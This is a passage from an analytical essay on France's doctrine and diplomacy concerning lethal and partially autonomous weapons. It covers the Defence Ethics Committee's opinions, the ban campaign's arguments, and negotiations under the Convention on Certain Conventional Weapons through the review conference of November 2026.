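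In an appendix on French military doctrine, the Defence Ethics Committee acknowledged that the Red Cross regards as autonomous some systems that France calls semi-autonomous, and that this difference affects how to classify weapons already in service. The committee also quoted de Ganay and Gouttefarde's definition of LAWS, taken from Jeangène Vilmer, which could cover the munition in the second row if read literally. It adopted narrower wording, although Jeangène Vilmer was one of its members.

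Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions from states and international organisations and found that their emphases differed widely. The Dutch definition covers weapons that select targets matching set criteria after a human decides to deploy them, if nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. That would include the munition with the failed radio link. China's 2018 definition requires, among other things, that nobody can terminate the weapon and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. A government that uses such a narrow definition can call for a ban while giving up almost nothing.

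### Did France give up a weapon nobody wants?

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that definitions limited to future systems draw attention away from existing weapons and leave them outside any ban. Critics can make a similar complaint about France. Jeangène Vilmer raised it against his own committee in June 2021, asking whether France had defined lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as "something nobody ever wanted" and, by rejecting them, legitimised the more realistic partially autonomous systems (PALWS). He called this "a legitimate concern".

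He answered that the committee had not intended to legitimise any kind of autonomous weapon. Designers add autonomy by degrees, he wrote, though people tend to assume that a weapon either is or is not autonomous. Giving the intermediate weapons a separate name focuses the debate on the ones that matter, and whether they are acceptable depends on the safeguards.

He is right that the distinction makes it easier to discuss the Harop and similar weapons. But he defends the Defence Ethics Committee's intentions, and the objection is about the effect of its advice. In a heading, the committee described PALWS as systems that "may prove necessary and legitimate in certain circumstances". One of its six guiding principles is that any future refusal of LAWS, in French or international law, should not extend to PALWS that remain under human command. The committee is arguing for permitting PALWS under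 conditions, and those conditions are only advice to the minister.

The objection goes too far in treating the renunciation as empty. Jeangène Vilmer himself wrote that full autonomy would make a weapon unpredictable and that no one wants it, but the committee had admitted that a commander might sometimes benefit from a weapon that overrode its specifications. An army facing a fast attack, for example, might want a swarm whose drones could assign one another new kinds of target, but the committee's rules would require command approval first. France gave up some useful weapons, though far fewer than it would under a ban on all weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

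### Supervision at machine speed

Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a German group critical of the military, raised another objection in *Frankreich* (2021), a short comment on Jeangène Vilmer's article. The comment argued that the French would let machines do almost everything as long as a human took the final decision, and that nobody could take that decision competently given the speed and the amount of material.

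This is a serious problem for software that proposes targets to an officer, but it does not fit a PALWS, because the committee did not require a human decision just before each shot. The commander makes that decision when setting the mission. The members wanted soldiers to follow the system's progress and be able to take control when necessary, and they warned against treating people as a last resort when the automation fails. However, an operator facing a swarm may only have time to watch. The members counted faster reactions among the main advantages of PALWS, but they also listed the risk that speed would gradually remove humans.

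In December 2025 José Gonzalez, a deputy of the Rassemblement national, asked Pêcheur what happens to responsibility when a soldier has no time to question an AI's output. Pêcheur told the Assemblée nationale that human responsibility remained central and that the use of AI had to remain strictly subordinate to the commander's assessment, with a duty to report. He said this responsibility could not take the form of a simple "red button", because the pace of operations would not always allow it.

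That concedes much of the objection. If nobody can intervene in time, human control consists of orders given beforehand and accountability afterwards. This may be enough for a radar in an empty desert, where little is likely to change in 40 minutes. In a town, a bus could stop beside the target seconds before the strike, and no one could call it off.

### The opinion of January 2025

The ministry later asked the committee about military AI as a whole. The members replied in January 2025 with the *Avis*, which appeared in English as the ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*. Pêcheur was still chair, but Bentégeat and Jeangène Vilmer had left.

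The committee repeated word for word its 2021 statement that France's highest values and its constitutional order require human responsibility "in all circumstances". It again asked for legal reviews throughout a system's life. It left the line between LAWS and PALWS unchanged, adding only that military AI is a much broader subject than autonomous weapons.

The new opinion covered the decision-support software that the committee had set aside in 2021. It said that commanders and operators must keep the right to decide differently from the machine, and that the armed forces must accept their doubts about its results as legitimate. This would help an officer who receives a list of targets, if he has time to think about it. The members also recommended that, where appropriate, command be able to adjust the level of automation to the circumstances. They thought more automation might be necessary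 in high-intensity combat or against a saturation attack, when officers also have the least time to question the machine's results.

The committee became more permissive about research. In 2021 it had wanted controls to prevent a drift towards weapons that could escape human control. Now it wrote that research programmes must remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions", because France needs to know what an enemy could use. It still asked for ethical reflection on the results. The 2021 advice against manufacturing LAWS still stands, but France could come close to having such a weapon by building a working prototype before that advice applied. Pêcheur told deputies in December 2025 that the committee's next opinion would deal with high-intensity combat.

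## The campaign for a ban treaty and France's answer at the United Nations

Campaigners against killer robots wanted a treaty that, unlike the Defence Ethics Committee's advice, would bind France and every other state that joined. In April 2018, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged Parly to support such a treaty. That November, the coalition set out the full case in its report on France, under its French name, the Campagne contre les robots tueurs.

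### The case for binding law

France's president had just rejected machines that decide to kill, and Wareham could not see why France refused to write human control into law. French officials had answered that France "cannot ban something that does not exist". They had also suggested that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might aim more accurately than weapons under human control.

France and Germany were proposing a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither of which would be legally binding. Wareham called these "ineffective half-measures" and suspected that the two governments mostly wanted to be seen doing something. She asked France to support treaty negotiations and to pass a national law against developing killer robots.

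In its 2018 report, the Campagne contre les robots tueurs began with a moral argument that a machine without compassion or doubt should never choose to kill a person. It appealed to the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war under which the "laws of humanity" and the public conscience still apply where no treaty covers a weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon, which is a reason to want a treaty.

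The campaign also feared that software would misidentify people who did not look or move as its programmers expected, and might mistake a crutch for a rifle or a wheelchair for a vehicle. Once somebody had written the software, the weapons would be cheap to copy, and armed groups or repressive police forces could get them.

The report predicted that no machine would be able to apply distinction and proportionality in the foreseeable future. That prediction is the weakest part of the case, because AI has improved greatly since 2018. The objections to delegating killing to machines and to mass-producing them cheaply would still hold if they became very accurate.

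The campaign argued that existing law was not enough because international humanitarian law (IHL) restricts how armies use weapons but does not stop states from developing and stockpiling them. Few states carry out the legal reviews that Article 36 requires, and each follows its own procedure. The campaign also expected a treaty to influence states that refused to sign it, since investors avoid weapons that others have banned. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them.

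### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The campaign cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early, and added that the ban had not stopped civilian or military research on other lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross used the same precedent in its advocacy paper for the November review conference, and warned that the risks would be much harder to control after large-scale deployment (ICRC, 2026).

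The comparison is imperfect because a ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to verify. The 1995 protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which an inspector can often recognise from their hardware. Autonomy can depend entirely on software, so a drone that waits for an operator's approval today could attack without it after an update.

Cluster munitions are a more awkward precedent for France. These weapons scatter small bombs, some of which do not explode on impact and kill civilians later. According to the Campagne contre les robots tueurs, when talks on a ban began, France argued that its forces needed the weapons and that existing law was sufficient. It did not at first support the Oslo process, which produced the treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It later changed its position, signed the treaty in 2008 and finished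 destroying its stocks in 2016, more than two years early. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, so France has already accepted a ban that the main military powers did not join.

### Three research programmes

The campaign suspected that France's diplomacy was timid because the ministry and the arms industry wanted to join the race for autonomous weapons, and it named three programmes.

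| Programme | Leading companies | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| nEUROn, from 2003 | Dassault Aviation | An unmanned aircraft that detects, locates and recognises ground targets autonomously and can fire at very short notice |
| FURIOUS | Safran | Three ground robots and a drone to work with an infantry section, including the eRider, a light vehicle capable of partly or fully autonomous missions |
| Man-Machine Teaming, from 2018 | Dassault Aviation and Thales | A "cognitive air system" whose machines learn from experience and work with the crew instead of only carrying out its commands |

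None of these aims includes letting a machine decide to fire. nEUROn comes closest, because an aircraft that recognises its own targets and fires very quickly leaves a person little time to check. The programmes show that France was developing more autonomy, but not that it was breaking its promise.

The campaign quoted experts at the French government's defence and security secretariat, who expected the lethal function of future robots to be just an "additional option" on machines that also had civilian uses. If they were right, a later government could go back on the promise without starting a new programme.

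In December 2018 Élisabeth Toutut-Picard, a deputy from Macron's party, raised the same three programmes in a written question to Parly, *Systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* (Toutut-Picard, 2018). She asked what the government was doing in practice to prevent killer robots, and whether it would support a treaty and a national law. The ministry replied on 19 March 2019, 17 days before the Saclay speech. It rejected immediate treaty negotiations and did not mention the programmes or a national law.

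### What France answered

The ministry gave Toutut-Picard two reasons against a ban. First, states had no agreed definition of LAWS, and current technology would not produce such weapons soon. Second, a ban would be ineffective because the main powers able to build them would very probably not ratify it. The ministry questioned the value of a preventive rule shared only by the states it was least likely to concern. It preferred to work gradually towards principles that all states could accept.

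The Campagne contre les robots tueurs had already answered the first point by pointing out that states settle definitions while they negotiate, as they did for chemical weapons and cluster munitions, and that even a political declaration needs a definition. A ban also costs less before anyone owns the weapons, because there are no stocks to destroy.

The point about the main powers is harder to answer. Russia and Ukraine did not join the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used those weapons since 2022. The American manufacturer's decision suggests that a treaty can still affect companies in countries that stay outside it, but this does little to help soldiers whose enemy makes its own weapons. The campaign replied only that France could still take a different position despite Russian and American opposition.

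The ministry's AI task force added in September 2019 that a preventive ban would hinder the legal and ethical response to the technology. It could do so if states argued about definitions for years and neglected testing and legal reviews. But a treaty could require both, and France could improve its own reviews while states negotiated.

In July 2020, after about thirty hearings and visits to Brussels and Washington, de Ganay and Gouttefarde sided with the government. They called the French position "realistic" and thought a preventive ban would be futile because LAWS did not exist. They also feared that a vague debate about killer robots would discredit all military AI. France had fallen behind on aerial drones, and they did not want it to repeat the mistake. They favoured continued talks in the CCW and thought states could agree on a political commitment, with regular reviews of the technology.

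French officials also wanted to keep studying LAWS to defend against them. A treaty could allow this, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows research on protection against chemical weapons.

### Why refuse to ban a useless weapon?

Parly said at Saclay that fully autonomous weapons were of no operational interest, and the two deputies reached the same conclusion. If they are right, France would lose nothing by banning them and might gain some protection from the "irresponsible states" that Parly expected to build them. The weapons do not yet exist, but that is no reason to refuse a ban, since the laser ban also came early.

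France's refusal of a ban treaty makes more sense if it was worried about weapons other than killer robots. The campaign wanted to prohibit autonomy in choosing and attacking targets, which would cover many of the partially autonomous systems (PALWS) that the ethics committee later defended. Such a ban might also affect defences already in service. The Campagne contre les robots tueurs listed the French SAMP/T anti-missile system and Galix, which protects armoured vehicles and has a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the crew no time to react.

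However, this concern does not justify refusing to negotiate within the CCW, where France could block any definition it disliked. France could have opened talks, proposed its narrow definition and refused anything broader. The result would have disappointed the campaigners, but it would have made Parly's promise an international rule.

Legal scholars disagree about whether new law is necessary. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that weapons would become autonomous gradually and that a ban would fail. They preferred common standards based on existing law, which is close to what France wanted in 2019. Rebecca Crootof, another American legal scholar, pointed out in 2016 that war crimes require a wilful act, so an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation for which no individual is criminally liable. She proposed making the state pay for the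 harm, which would be possible without a ban. France's insistence on the responsibility of command does not fully close this gap, because a commander may have acted carefully and still be unable to explain why the weapon killed civilians.

The Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich criticised the French distinction between full and partial autonomy as excessively formal in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)* (2026), a report for the National Assembly's European affairs committee. He feared that states would build weapons just below any agreed threshold and cross it in wartime. He compared this, with some reservations, to countries that stay close to a nuclear capability. He wanted the test to be whether a person really controls the use of force.

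Pribetich wrote that a PALWS leaves the final decision to engage to a human. The ethics committee's definition is looser because it lets the weapon engage targets within limits that command has set. If Pribetich, a deputy who studied the subject for months, describes the doctrine differently from the committee, other governments may also misunderstand what France is offering to ban. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green deputy, complained in a debate on 15 July 2026 that the doctrine was unclear when commanders can adjust the level of automation, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026).

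### From a declaration to two tiers

France and Germany proposed a political declaration in November 2017, at the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The following April they jointly told the group that humans should continue to make the final decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. Campaigners could agree with nearly all of this statement, but they wanted its principles in a treaty.

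By August 2018 a majority of the 88 states at the GGE wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over critical functions. The Campagne contre les robots tueurs recorded that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed a treaty or any other measure. France again proposed a declaration, which was more than the opponents would accept but separated France from the majority.

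The same meeting produced ten guiding principles, which the ministry presented to Toutut-Picard as the first results of its gradual approach. Under these principles, IHL applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones, humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and states should consider the risks of proliferation, hacking and acquisition by terrorists. In November 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed the list with an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction.

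De Ganay and Gouttefarde called the principles a decisive step taken on France's initiative. The principles do not ban any weapon, and states that rejected a treaty, including Russia and the United States, agreed to them because they mostly restated obligations those states already accepted.

In September 2021 France and Germany proposed a different framework, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The first tier is close to Parly's refusal at Saclay, and the second resembles the ethics committee's conditions for PALWS. The proposed ban was a change of position for France, whose officials had earlier said that such weapons could not be banned because they did not exist.

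The Sixth Review Conference followed from 13 to 17 December 2021, with the French ambassador Yann Hwang as president. Hwang could look for a compromise but could not overrule a state that blocked it. Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, an analysis for the Belgian research institute GRIP, judged the conference a failure because states did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. He asked whether they should negotiate outside the CCW, as they had over cluster munitions. This was the last major CCW conference on the subject while Parly was minister.

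### French diplomacy after Parly

In July 2022, two months after Parly left office, France, Germany and five other European countries submitted a joint paper supporting the two-tier approach. The UN General Assembly also took up the subject, adopting resolutions in 2023 and 2024. It can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so Russia or the United States cannot block them alone. *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, its resolution of 1 December 2025, affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

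France also returned to political declarations at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, where 27 states pledged not to use lethal autonomous weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. The pledge extended Parly's promise to other countries, but it still had no legal force.

By 2026 France had moved closer to supporting a treaty. Pribetich listed it with Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain among the countries that had backed the idea of a legally binding instrument. At the July debate in the Assemblée nationale, Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from Macron's party, put France in a middle group with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. He placed this group between about twenty states, such as Austria and Mexico, that wanted an immediate ban and the United States, which considered existing law sufficient. Both accounts can be true, because France could want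 binding rules but a narrower ban than Austria does.

Deputies from several parties supported Pribetich's call for a treaty, but some worried about its scope. Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, of the centre-right Horizons group, distinguished a ban on weapons beyond all human control from a ban on every weapon with some autonomy. Pribetich's *Amendement N° AE20* (2026) added the word "lethal" to the title of his resolution so that it would not cover non-lethal or support equipment. Aurélien Saintoul, the left-wing deputy who had questioned Rondepierre about killer robots, supported negotiations but called the CCW an ideal place for insincere states to stall them.

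### The conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. France's national human rights commission is an independent body that advises the government and parliament. On 10 November, six days before the conference opened, it urged the government to work for negotiations on an additional CCW protocol and recommended what the protocol should contain (CNCDH, 2026). The commission accepted France's preferred forum but wanted the talks to produce law.

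By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia had already delayed the start by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union. Delegates could not adopt an agenda and had to continue their talks informally.

The 128 member states reached an agreement early on Saturday 21 November, after five days. They will draw up an international instrument on LAWS over the next two years. Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) reports that some countries rejected the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. A majority wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the states left the instrument's legal force undecided.

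The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the talks would have to determine which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The two-tier approach that France had supported since 2021 makes the same division. Le Quotidien also reports the Red Cross's more specific proposal to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people. The Red Cross's ban would go further than France's, since a weapon can target people while staying within its commander's orders.

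Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and said it did not really open the way to a binding treaty. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that delay endangers civilians because armies are already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. The states now have until late 2028 to produce a text, and any one of them can still block it.
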